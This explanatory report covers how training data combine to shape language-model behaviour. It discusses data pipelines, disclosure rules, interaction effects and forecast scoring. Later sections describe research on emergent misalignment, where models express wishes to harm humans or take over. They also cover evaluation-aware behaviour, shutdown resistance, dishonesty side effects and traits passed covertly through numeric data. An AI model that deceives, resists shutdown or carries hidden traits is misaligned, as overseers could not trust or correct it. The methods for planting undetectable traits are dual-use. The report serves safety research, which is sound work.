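# Predicting how combined data shapes the behaviour of an AI system

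## What data goes into an AI system and how training combines it

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability of each possible next token. This computation depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program starts with random weights and changes them a little at a time, over trillions of tokens of example text, until the model's predictions come close to the text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training on conversations, feedback and practice tasks.

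The finished system's behaviour therefore depends on data from many places, and developers, regulators and researchers often want to know in advance how one body of data will affect it, such as whether a set of medical dialogues will also change how the model answers legal questions. Training the model to find out is slow and expensive. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts the training time for its largest model, with 32 billion weights, at about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, or $2.75 million at rental prices. A forecaster who wants an answer sooner has to start from the data and how training combines them.

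### Data sources and the stages at which they enter

Olmo 3 is a useful example because its developers, led by the Allen Institute for AI, published the data and code for every stage of training. In pretraining, the model learned from up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, computer code and similar material. Mid-training used 100 billion tokens, which combined the best of the pretraining data with mathematics and coding problems, questions and answers, instructions and worked reasoning. A third stage used 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size, to train the model to handle long documents. Mid-training used less than 2% of the tokens, but the developers relied on it to improve mathematics, code and general knowledge, so a source's share of the tokens may not reflect its importance.

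These stages produce a base model, which continues text but does not reliably behave as an assistant. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It begins with fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, in this case prompts with complete example answers. Preference training follows, using pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Ettinger and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one and measures both changes against a frozen copy of the starting model.

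The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable. A program can score mathematics and code by comparing the answer with a known solution or running the code against tests. For ordinary conversation, developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores texts against a written rubric. Researchers also use LLM judges to measure the behaviour of finished models. Reinforcement learning makes it harder to predict behaviour by reading the data, because the developer supplies only the tasks and the scoring, and the model writes the text it learns from during training.

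Commercial developers draw on further sources. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers content from partners, interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, and examples of knowledge work by experienced professionals. OpenAI also used synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Training one model on the output of another is called distillation. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists sources including chats and coding sessions from users who allow it, employees' use of internal models, and "acquired physical texts". Neither company says at which stage it used each source, so the right-hand column below follows common practice.

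| Data source | What it consists of | Usual stage |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled text and public datasets | Web pages, code, reference works, papers | Pretraining; the best of it again in mid-training |
| Licensed or purchased material | Archives, private databases, physical texts | Pretraining and mid-training |
| Human demonstrations | Answers and work samples by contractors and professionals | Fine-tuning |
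| Preference pairs | Two answers to one prompt, with a judgement between them | Preference training |
| Other models' output | Synthetic problems, answers, worked reasoning | Any stage, above all mid-training and post-training |
| Practice tasks with automatic rewards | Problems with known answers, code with tests | Reinforcement learning |
| User data | Chats, coding sessions, ratings | Mostly post-training |
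| Run-time documents and images | Uploaded files, search results, photographs | After training; the weights stay as they are |

The last row lists a different kind of data, which reaches the model as input rather than through training. A document that a user uploads can change an answer completely, but how a system weighs such input against its training is a separate problem.

### What collection does to the data

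Developers process all of these sources before training, first by removing duplicates. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), on a language model small enough to run on a personal device, reports that this step removed 11.6% of all tokens, mostly because several of the web datasets in the pool were themselves selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Datasets with different names and publishers can thus contain the same pages, which makes it harder to treat each dataset as a separate cause of the model's behaviour. The developers also deleted 2.3 million documents (0.4% of the tokens) that shared a sequence of about 13 tokens with a benchmark question, since training on the test questions would make the model's scores misleadingly high.

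Quality filters remove much more data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods of detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, includes the recipe for Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. For the web portion, a small automatic classifier ranked an already cleaned and deduplicated collection by quality, and only the top 10% was used for training.

Such classifiers often learn their standards from other models. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a model with 0.6 billion weights first scores documents by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For the quality classifier, people labelled 5,000 Chinese samples and used them to fine-tune a much larger model as an annotator. A language model can therefore shape later models by sorting their training data, even if it writes none of it.

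Developers weight the data last. They distinguish the pool, which is everything they have cleaned and kept, from the mixture they train on. Ettinger and colleagues drew their mixture of about 6 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion and repeated the documents they rated highly, so their model may have been trained on a given document in the pool several times or not at all. Repetition also varies within a family of models. Olmo 2's smaller versions were trained on one pass over their data, and the largest on one and a half. A forecast based only on the pool therefore assumes different data from what the model was trained on.

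### What developers disclose

Fully open models are the exception, and companies that sell access to their models generally keep the mixture secret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety and capability report released with the model in July, has more than 190 pages but covers the data sources in one paragraph. That paragraph describes a "proprietary mix" of openly accessible web material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It names Anthropic's web crawler and mentions deduplication and classification among the cleaning methods, but gives no quantities and names no datasets. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, lists the sources in more detail, with separate mentions of paid contractors, data-labelling services, consenting users and data from inside the company.

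European Union law now requires somewhat more. Under Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content on an official template. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), the duty began on 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duty began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) extends the duty to every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning. Providers must list the large public datasets they used, describe what they crawled, state whether they trained on user data, and name any publicly available models that generated synthetic data. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover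 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission lets providers leave out information that is important for prediction. It does not require "the exact mix and composition of data sources". Providers give only a total for each type of content, such as text or images, by ticking one of three ranges. OpenAI and Anthropic both ticked the top range for text, more than 10 trillion tokens. The middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion, so Olmo 3 would share it with a model trained on a thousandth as much text. A developer can also drop a dataset between versions, as Anthropic has done with Claude, without changing which ranges it ticks. The mandatory sections also exclude documents supplied at run time, although the Commission acknowledges in a footnote that these may significantly influence outputs.

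Compliance has been slow and incomplete. Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries in January 2026. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker that grew out of their work at Trinity College Dublin, now lists 80, along with 46 models that appear to need a summary but have none. It grades GPT-6 Astra C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and gives Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+. Only the French developer Pleias has an A+ for both. The Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had yet named the specific websites it crawled, and that most users of Common Crawl did not specify the version, which is needed to look up the pages it held. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's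 first requests for information*.

A comparable law in California requires high-level summaries of training data. In March, a court refused to suspend the law while Elon Musk's company xAI challenges it (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026).

### One training step

Training consists of one operation, repeated. The program takes a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse. It then works out, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. These slopes together form the gradient. The update is:

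**new weights = old weights − step size × gradient**

Because of the minus sign, each update moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Practical training programs also rescale the gradient and carry over part of the previous gradients. For the largest Olmo 3 model, each batch held about 8 million tokens, and pretraining took nearly 700,000 updates. The step size rose during the first 2,000 updates and then fell to about a tenth of its peak, so the same page could move the weights further early in the run than late in it.

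As a toy example of how sources combine, suppose a model has one weight, *w*, which sets how confident its answers sound on a scale from 0 to 10. The training data contain a medical textbook passage with a confidence of 8 and a forum post with a confidence of 2. The loss on each is half the squared difference between *w* and its confidence, so the gradient is *w* minus that confidence. Training starts at *w* = 4 with a step size of 0.1.

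On its own, the textbook passage gives a gradient of 4 − 8 = −4 and would raise *w* to 4.4, while the forum post gives 4 − 2 = 2 and would lower *w* to 3.8. In a joint batch, the program averages the two gradients to −1, and *w* becomes 4.1. After many such updates, *w* settles at 5, a level of confidence found in neither source. With three textbook passages for every forum post, it settles at 6.5.

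No one can tell from the final value of 5 that the sources were at 8 and 2, because sources at 6 and 4, or a single source at 5, would have led to the same number. If the model uses the same weight to answer legal questions, those answers will also come out at 5, even though the data contained no law. Someone who knows both sources but not their proportions can predict only that *w* will end up between 2 and 8. Readers of the EU summaries are in roughly that position, but with far more sources.

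The order of the examples matters even here, because each gradient depends on the weight's value after the earlier examples. If the program takes one example at a time, *w* is 4.16 after both when the textbook comes first and 4.22 when the forum post comes first.

Real models are harder to forecast than this one because weights in successive layers multiply one another's effects, so the output is not a simple average. For example, suppose an output is the product of two weights, both equal to 1. Training on one dataset alone raises the first weight to 2, which raises the output from 1 to 2. Training on another dataset alone does the same through the second weight. Adding both increases to the original output gives a forecast of 3, but a model trained on both datasets produces 4.

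Models memorise some passages word for word, especially ones that recur in the data, so merging texts does not always blur them. But the weights that reproduce a memorised passage are also used for other texts, and they contain no record of where the passage came from.

To find out what a dataset does, researchers usually fine-tune an existing model on it, often using low-rank adapters (LoRA) to reduce the number of weights they train. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. The correction to a table of weights is the product of two narrower tables, and has the same shape as the original. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, adapters of width 16 need about 131,000 new numbers instead of 16.8 million. Researchers can add or remove the correction because it is a separate file, but everything in the fine-tuning data is still merged inside it.

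Because a model's weights are not labelled, much of the research on what it has learned looks instead at its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. These are hard to read directly because one number usually helps represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that re-expresses the activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. These entries are called features, and many of them match a recognisable topic or trait. Anthropic used features to investigate particular behaviours of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

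## Stating a prediction about data so that it can be tested

A testable forecast specifies the starting model, the training recipe, the dataset, the behaviour (with the prompts and rubric used to measure it) and the comparison model. A forecast such as "these medical dialogues will make the model more cautious" is too vague to test because it leaves out which model, how much training and what counts as caution.

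### Measuring the effect of a dataset

For *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues wrote more than 5,000 forecasting questions of this type. Each combines one of 17 models, one of 32 fine-tuning datasets and one of 16 failure modes, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy). The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make the failure mode more frequent. The researchers used the same training settings for a given model on every dataset. They measured each failure mode with 200 multiple-choice questions, each with exactly one misaligned answer. The model answered every question 20 times, and its score was the share of its answers that were misaligned.

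Free-form answers need a rubric to be scored consistently. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) used 75 to 96 prompts for each behaviour and had an LLM judge score every answer as 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1. Its rubric for resisting shutdown gives 0 to a fond goodbye and 1 to a request for a postponement. The same model could score much higher under a rubric that counted sentiment as resistance.

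The effect of a dataset is then a difference between two trained models:

**effect = score of the model trained with the dataset − score of the model trained the same way without it**

In fine-tuning studies, the model "without it" is often the starting model, before any fine-tuning, so the difference also includes changes that fine-tuning on any data would have caused. To allow for this, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their models on six harmless question-and-answer sets, on subjects such as astronomy and law, and recorded how much the rate of each failure mode changed. They count a failure mode as having emerged only if its rise is statistically significant and also larger than this change. Statistical significance alone was too weak a test, since a rise of half a percentage point could pass.

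Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models to follow single values, such as honesty, and measured the change in other values. They rescaled each rise by dividing it by the gap between the starting score and 100%, so an increase from 60% to 70% counts as 0.25, and so does one from 90% to 92.5%. A forecaster therefore has to state which scale a forecast uses.

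### Easier and harder targets

The loss is usually the easiest quantity to predict, because it averages over many tokens and training acts on it directly. Benchmark scores are harder to predict, partly because small models get almost every difficult question wrong, so the score barely changes. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) avoids this problem on open-ended benchmarks by measuring how well a model predicts the text of the correct answer, which is a kind of loss. Its formula uses a model's size, its number of training tokens and the shares of eight types of text. Among models left out of the fitting, the formula explained about 91% of the variation on a typical benchmark.

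In-domain behaviour comes next, followed by side effects that the forecaster knows to look for. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, training on a value consistently made models follow that value more, but the best method of predicting the effect on other values was only moderately accurate.

The hardest side effect to predict is one that nobody has named. The forecaster has to think of the behaviour as well as judge its likelihood, and no one can check the forecast until someone writes a test for it. Ye and colleagues give the example of a business-skills dataset used to train Claude Opus 4.7, which turned out after deployment to have increased dishonesty. In their open-ended trials, a language model read a dataset and listed four possible side effects. For 19% of the datasets, none of the four matched the intended behaviour. These trials were still easier than the real problem, because the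 researchers already had a behaviour and a rubric to compare the guesses with.

### Interaction

Two datasets can do more together than their separate effects would suggest, or less. If f is the measured behaviour, the interaction of datasets A and B is:

**interaction = f(A and B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither)**

If the two effects added up, the model trained on both A and B would score f(A) + f(B) − f(neither). The interaction is the difference between its actual score and that sum, so measuring it takes four models, trained on A, B, both and neither. Medical researchers use the same four groups to test two treatments at once, and *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) reviews the history of this design.

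Two invented examples show how much interaction can matter. The behaviour in both is a customer-service model hiding fees from customers. In the policy example, dataset A contains documents describing a company that hides its fees, and dataset B trains the model to act as that company's assistant. In the dialogue example, A and B are two collections of conversations in which agents hide fees.

| Training data | Policy example | Dialogue example |
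|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 2% |
| A only | 2% | 50% |
| B only | 3% | 50% |
| Both | 40% | 52% |
| Interaction | 40 − 2 − 3 + 2 = 37 points | 52 − 50 − 50 + 2 = −46 points |

In the policy example, a developer who tests each dataset separately on a clean model sees changes of 0 and 1 point and approves both. The model trained on both datasets then hides fees 40% of the time.

Any method that removes one item at a time fails on the dialogue example. Removing either collection lowers the rate only from 52% to 50%, although either one alone is enough to raise it by 48 points. An auditor who removes A, puts it back and then removes B will conclude that neither matters much. The auditor has to remove both to find the cause, and 20 datasets make 190 pairs to try. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) describes the same failure in finance, where leaving out one factor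 at a time can assign no credit to either of two factors.

This pattern is likely in real training data, because many web datasets contain the same pages. *Integrated Influence* (2025) points out that deleting an example removes only the information that no other example contains. This problem affects both removal experiments and influence functions, which estimate the result of a removal without retraining. Adding up separate scores can lead to the opposite error, overstating the joint effect. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes near-duplicates that each look highly influential, although adding both has about the same effect as adding one. In the dialogue example, the separate effects add up to 96 points, but the joint effect is 50.

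The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the joint effect among datasets by averaging each one's contribution over every order in which they could be added. It gives each dialogue collection 25 points. In the policy example, A gets 18.5 and B gets 19.5, which add up to the joint effect of 38. But an exact calculation requires a model for every combination of datasets, or 1,024 models for ten datasets. A developer also could not tell from a credit of 25 points that removing one collection would achieve almost nothing.

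Interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose the rates are 2% with neither dataset, 10% with either and 50% with both. The interaction is 32 percentage points, but each dataset multiplies the rate by five whether or not the other is present, so there is no interaction on a ratio scale. Some studies also report half the quantity defined here. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) switched five components of small language models on and off, and reported a largest average pairwise interaction of 0.012 nats (a unit of loss). Under that convention, switching on one component changed the benefit of the other by about 0.024 nats, in models whose total loss was about 3.7.

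Those components were not datasets, but Hamidieh and colleagues also found that allowing for interactions between types of text improved their benchmark forecasts only slightly, so that they explained 91.2% of the variation instead of 90.6%. Code combined with mathematics or science did better than their separate effects would predict, and mathematics combined with books did worse. However, small interactions in loss and benchmark scores are weak evidence about behaviours like hiding fees, because a behaviour can go from rare to common in a few situations without much effect on an average over thousands of texts.

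### Retraining noise

Training the same model twice on the same data gives different results if the random seed differs, because the seed sets the order of the examples and the initial values of any new weights. This variation is retraining noise, and an effect has to stand out from it. Suppose a researcher trains five models with a dataset and five without it, and measures how often each flatters the user. The percentages here are invented:

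| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the dataset | 4 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| With the dataset | 8 | 5 | 11 | 6 | 10 | 8 |

The estimated effect is 3 points, but training only one model of each kind could have shown anything from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 8. Even with five of each, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or as high as 6. Halving the standard error takes four times as many models, as *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes for the removal of single examples. Measuring an interaction as precisely as a single effect also takes four times as many runs in total, because an interaction combines four noisy averages instead of two.

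Asking the same model more questions reduces the error in measuring that model, but not the variation between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), that variation was about twice the error bar that researchers usually quote. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports a small Llama model whose harmfulness score after fine-tuning was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Measuring the effects of single training examples takes a very large number of runs, and the experiment in *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 to measure 50 such effects.

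An average over training runs can also hide distinct outcomes. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes three runs of Llama 2 on data with 40% of the labels deliberately wrong. One model was unharmed, one lost 11% and one collapsed, so the average describes none of them. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat training as drawing one model at random from a range of possible models, and define the influence of data as a change in that range. They found examples whose removal greatly changed the spread of results but hardly moved the average. Forecasters should therefore state whether they are predicting the average over many runs or the behaviour of one particular model, as in the setting studied in *MAGIC* (2025).

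Noise matters most when a forecast is about crossing a threshold. Ye and colleagues count a dataset as causing a behaviour only if the fine-tuned model scores above the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the starting model's score. Many of the effects they found were small, and a small effect can pass this test in one run and fail it in the next. When they repeated the fine-tuning, some datasets no longer produced their side effect.

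### Scoring forecasts

For forecasts of a quantity, the usual measure is R-squared:

**R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences from the average)**

R-squared is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that always predicts the average, and below 0 for one that does worse than that. When the models differ greatly in size, a high R-squared may show only that larger models do better, so the useful comparison is with a forecast that ignores what the data contain. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, Hamidieh and colleagues reached an R-squared of 0.41 using only model size and number of tokens, and 0.92 after adding the types of text.

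Rank correlation measures only how well a forecast orders the effects, from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. Liu and colleagues' best methods reached 0.45. The team also calculated the highest score these methods could reach, which is good practice. It was 0.89, because the methods predict the same effect of value A on value B as of B on A, while the real effects differ.

Accuracy on yes-or-no and multiple-choice forecasts means little unless it is compared with the score from guessing. Ye and colleagues asked 21 machine-learning researchers to read datasets and choose which of eight behaviours each would cause. The researchers chose the intended behaviour 21% of the time, against 12.5% by chance. But many of the datasets caused several of the eight behaviours. When any of these counted as correct, the researchers scored 63%, against 50% by chance. Because 67% of the datasets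 caused resistance to shutdown, someone who always gave that answer would have scored 67%, higher than the researchers.

Rare outcomes cause a similar problem. Only 22% of Chen and colleagues' test cases showed the failure mode, so a forecaster who always answers "no" is 78% accurate. They therefore also use AUROC, the probability that a forecaster rates a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where guessing scores 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Their best forecaster had an AUROC of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.134, while a forecaster who always says 22% would have a Brier score of about 0.17. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four inputs, had nearly the same AUROC, but its Brier score of 0.206 was worse than that of the constant 22% forecast.

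Direction and size need separate scores because a forecast can get one right and the other wrong. Suppose three datasets raise a behaviour by 2, 4 and 6 points, and the forecasts are 20, 40 and 60. The rank correlation is a perfect 1, but R-squared is −566. A forecast of +1 for an effect of −1 is only 2 points off, but it would lead a developer to the wrong decision. Hamidieh and colleagues trained small models on the mixtures that their formula rated best and worst for three benchmarks. The "best" mixture beat the "worst" in all six comparisons, but its gain over an evenly balanced mixture varied. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the gain was 2.1% for models with 30 million weights and 14.7% for models with 150 million. On a test of following instructions, the smaller model did 4.3% worse with the "best" mixture than with the balanced one.

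### Does prediction require understanding the model's internals?

All of these measurements can be made without looking inside the model. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that such measurements are not enough for AI alignment, which it defines as ensuring that an AI system is trying to do what a human wants. Developers align models mainly by choosing training data. The data shape the model's internal structure (the algorithms and representations it learns), which determines how the model behaves in situations that the data did not cover. Two models with different structures can do equally well in training, so good test results do not show how either will behave elsewhere. The paper concludes that alignment requires understanding how data shape structure and how structure shapes generalisation.

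They also argue that even data that specify the right behaviour perfectly may not produce it. The argument comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning developed by Sumio Watanabe. It considers an idealised learner that weighs every possible setting of the weights by how well it explains the data. With n examples, this learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of, approximately:

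**n × loss + λ × log n**

Here λ measures the solution's complexity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shortcut's loss is 0.01 higher than the intended solution's, but its λ is 20 lower. The rule then favours the shortcut until the learner has seen about 20,000 examples. Real training adjusts weights step by step and need not follow this rule, although Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small models approached a simpler solution before settling on a more complex one. The simpler solution generalised in that experiment, so favouring simplicity is not always harmful.

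*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) has since given strong support to the premise about hidden differences. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small models on the same statements about the relative positions of cities, changing only the random seed. The final losses were within 5% of one another. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between cities within the Americas or within the rest of the world, and tested it on angles involving both. Accuracy on this unfamiliar task ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and accuracy on the familiar task did not predict which models would do well.

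Yang and Park also showed that the internal structure caused the difference. When they trained two poor models to reproduce a good model's activations, accuracy after fine-tuning rose to 0.28 and 0.27. When they trained the models to reproduce the good model's outputs instead, accuracy stayed at about 0.07. Copying activations also helped in two small language models trained on ordinary text. But all 278 models had the same training data, so the data did not determine the structure. Someone who fully understood the dataset could have forecast the range of outcomes, but not where a particular model would fall within it.

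Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a model's internals are also useful for forecasting. Comparing activations gave a correlation of 0.45, while comparing written descriptions of the values gave 0.05. Comparing examples of the behaviour, which requires no access to the internals, recovered a substantial part of the difference.

The claim that understanding is necessary has less support. Chen and colleagues' best forecaster reached its AUROC of 0.80 by reading the data and testing the untrained model's answers, without examining the model's internals. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues anticipate the objection that trial and error may be enough. They reply that engineers built early steam engines without much theory but needed thermodynamics once pressures and temperatures rose. They also address the objection that neural networks are too complicated to understand, answering that sparse autoencoders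 have already found interpretable structure in large models. They concede, however, that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

Whether a prediction requires looking at the model's internals may depend on the dataset. Ye and colleagues designed their datasets using one small model, then trained five others on them. Side effects that every language model predicted from reading the dataset appeared in all five models 84% of the time, compared with 53% for side effects that none predicted. The side effects that are hardest to predict from the text therefore seem to depend more on the model being trained.

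## Behaviour that comes from combined data and appears in none of it

After training on some datasets, a model states facts or expresses preferences that appear in none of the documents. Researchers have produced such effects in many controlled experiments, but they disagree about the cause, and each explanation gives a forecaster something different to check before training.

### Facts inferred from scattered documents

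A model can learn a fact that its training data only imply. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, chose five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) and gave each a meaningless label such as "City 50337". They wrote thousands of statements giving the distance or direction between a labelled city and a known one. One distance places the labelled city on a circle, a second narrows it to two points, and a third usually rules out one of them. Together, the statements determine the city's location, although no single document contains it. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the labelled one, so the model could not simply use a neighbour's location.

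The researchers fine-tuned ten GPT-3.5 models, each on 25,225 of these examples. None of the examples included a question about what or where a labelled city was. The trained models could still answer questions about the city's name, country and typical food without writing out any reasoning. They consistently gave the correct answers more often for the right label than for the wrong ones. Their estimates of distances to far-off cities were wrong by 283 kilometres on average, and the errors were larger for cities within 2,000 kilometres, a range missing from the training data.

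This ability is called out-of-context reasoning because the evidence is in the training data, not in the prompt. A model without the fine-tuning failed to identify the cities when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt. The fine-tuned models had therefore probably learned the cities' identities during training, rather than recalling examples and working out the answer when asked. In other tasks, models estimated a coin's bias from records of single flips and wrote out a function's definition from input-output pairs. GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the functions, and GPT-4 did better on every task that both were tested on. Both models are now several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence about current models.

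A model may therefore still learn a dangerous fact after a developer deletes every statement of it from the training data. An auditor would not find a single document responsible, because the model was trained on 5,045 examples about each city and could have learned the same thing without any one of them.

Models can also act on descriptions of behaviour. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) recounts two experiments that show this. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the claim that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training included no demonstrations of this. Hua and colleagues trained a model on documents claiming that it adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code only during evaluations. The model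 then added type hints when the prompt stated or implied that an evaluation was under way. When the prompt only implied it, the model had to recognise the evaluation before it could apply the description.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In the best-known case, the training data contained only one narrow kind of misconduct. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws in response to simple programming requests. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, and according to Marks and colleagues it expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also produced it in models that had never had safety training (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025), so it cannot be only the loss of earlier safety training.

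Wrong medical advice, risky investment tips and recommendations of dangerous sports have the same effect. The data need not be harmful. One of the datasets in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) consists of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites a reinforcement learning case in which the rewards had no harmful content.

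How often these models misbehave depends heavily on the test. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on bad medical advice gave coherent but misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight standard questions 4.5% of the time. In another, four models trained on insecure code answered 2,000 ordinary chatbot prompts and averaged 28 on a scale of evil from 0 to 100. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn that the usual rates depend on the choice of questions, judge and threshold, and can reflect a loss of ability rather than misalignment. Across eight models and 13 datasets, they found models with similar overall rates that misbehaved in very different ways. A forecast of "emergent misalignment" is therefore too vague unless it specifies the behaviour.

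A change of this kind can also have nothing to do with morals. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, December 2025) describes a model trained to use archaic names for birds. Marks and colleagues report that after this training the model also gave the number of US states as 38. That was correct from 1876 to 1889, but a list of bird names contains no information about the number of states.

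### Traits passed on through numbers

A knowledgeable reader could have guessed the century from the bird names, but the data in *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) give a reader no clue to the behaviour they produce. The researchers gave one copy of a model, the teacher, a system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) telling it to love owls, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that was not in a strict number format and fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on the rest. The student named owls as its favourite animal much more often than the original model did. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction, did not show this increase, so training on numbers was not enough to cause it.

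Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. A teacher fine-tuned on insecure code wrote reasoning for mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that was harmless and reached the right answer. The student trained on this reasoning still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. Neither language models nor the researchers, who read many examples, could reliably detect the hidden traits in the data.

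The effect generally requires the teacher and student to come from the same model. Training on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. But GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because both started from the same weights.

Cloud and colleagues also proved that one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs are, provided that both began with the same weights. The simplest case shows why. Suppose a model's output is the dot product of its weights and its input x, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. If the teacher's weights differ from the student's by d, the teacher's output is higher by d · x. With half the squared difference as the loss, one step changes the student's weights by:

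**change = step size × (d · x) × x**

The dot product of this change with d is step size × (d · x)², which is never negative. An input unrelated to owls can therefore move the student towards the owl-loving teacher, but never away from it. The theorem does not specify how far the student moves, so it does not guarantee a noticeable preference.

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, managed without a teacher. For this preliminary research note, published in November, they trained a small Llama model on uniformly random numbers. They estimated how much each number in the data pushed the model towards or away from naming a certain animal as its favourite. Then they trained the original model again on the same lists, but without training it to predict the 27% of numbers that worked most strongly against that animal. The results are averages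 over five seeds:

| Animal | Named as favourite before training | Named after training without the opposing numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 17% | 80% |
| Cat | 2% | 54% |
| Lion | 13% | 47% |
| Wolf | 4% | 45% |

Leaving out numbers at random made almost no difference, but leaving out those that favoured an animal cut how often the model chose it to about zero. The rates for animals that the model rarely chose at the start, such as snakes and orangutans, rose to only 6–8%.

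Long and Paulo also found that the most effective numbers differ between models, even between models trained by the same recipe with different random seeds or data orders. The numbers are therefore not a fixed code for elephants. Someone could not predict a list's effect from the numbers alone, or from testing the list on another model trained by the same recipe.

### Data as evidence about a character

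According to the persona selection model, Marks and colleagues' explanation, a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining because it has to predict text by many kinds of people. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant. One can forecast the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give this answer to this prompt, because training will make the assistant more like that character. For example, a character who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely than others to wish people harm, and one who uses archaic bird names is more likely to live in the nineteenth century.

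Bayes' rule roughly describes the process, though gradient updates need not follow it exactly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model initially assigns a 99% probability to the assistant being honest and 1% to it being malicious. An honest assistant writes insecure code in 1% of answers and a malicious one in 50%. One insecure answer then raises the probability of malice to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the user had asked for insecure code, either kind of assistant would have supplied it, and the probability would have stayed at 1%.

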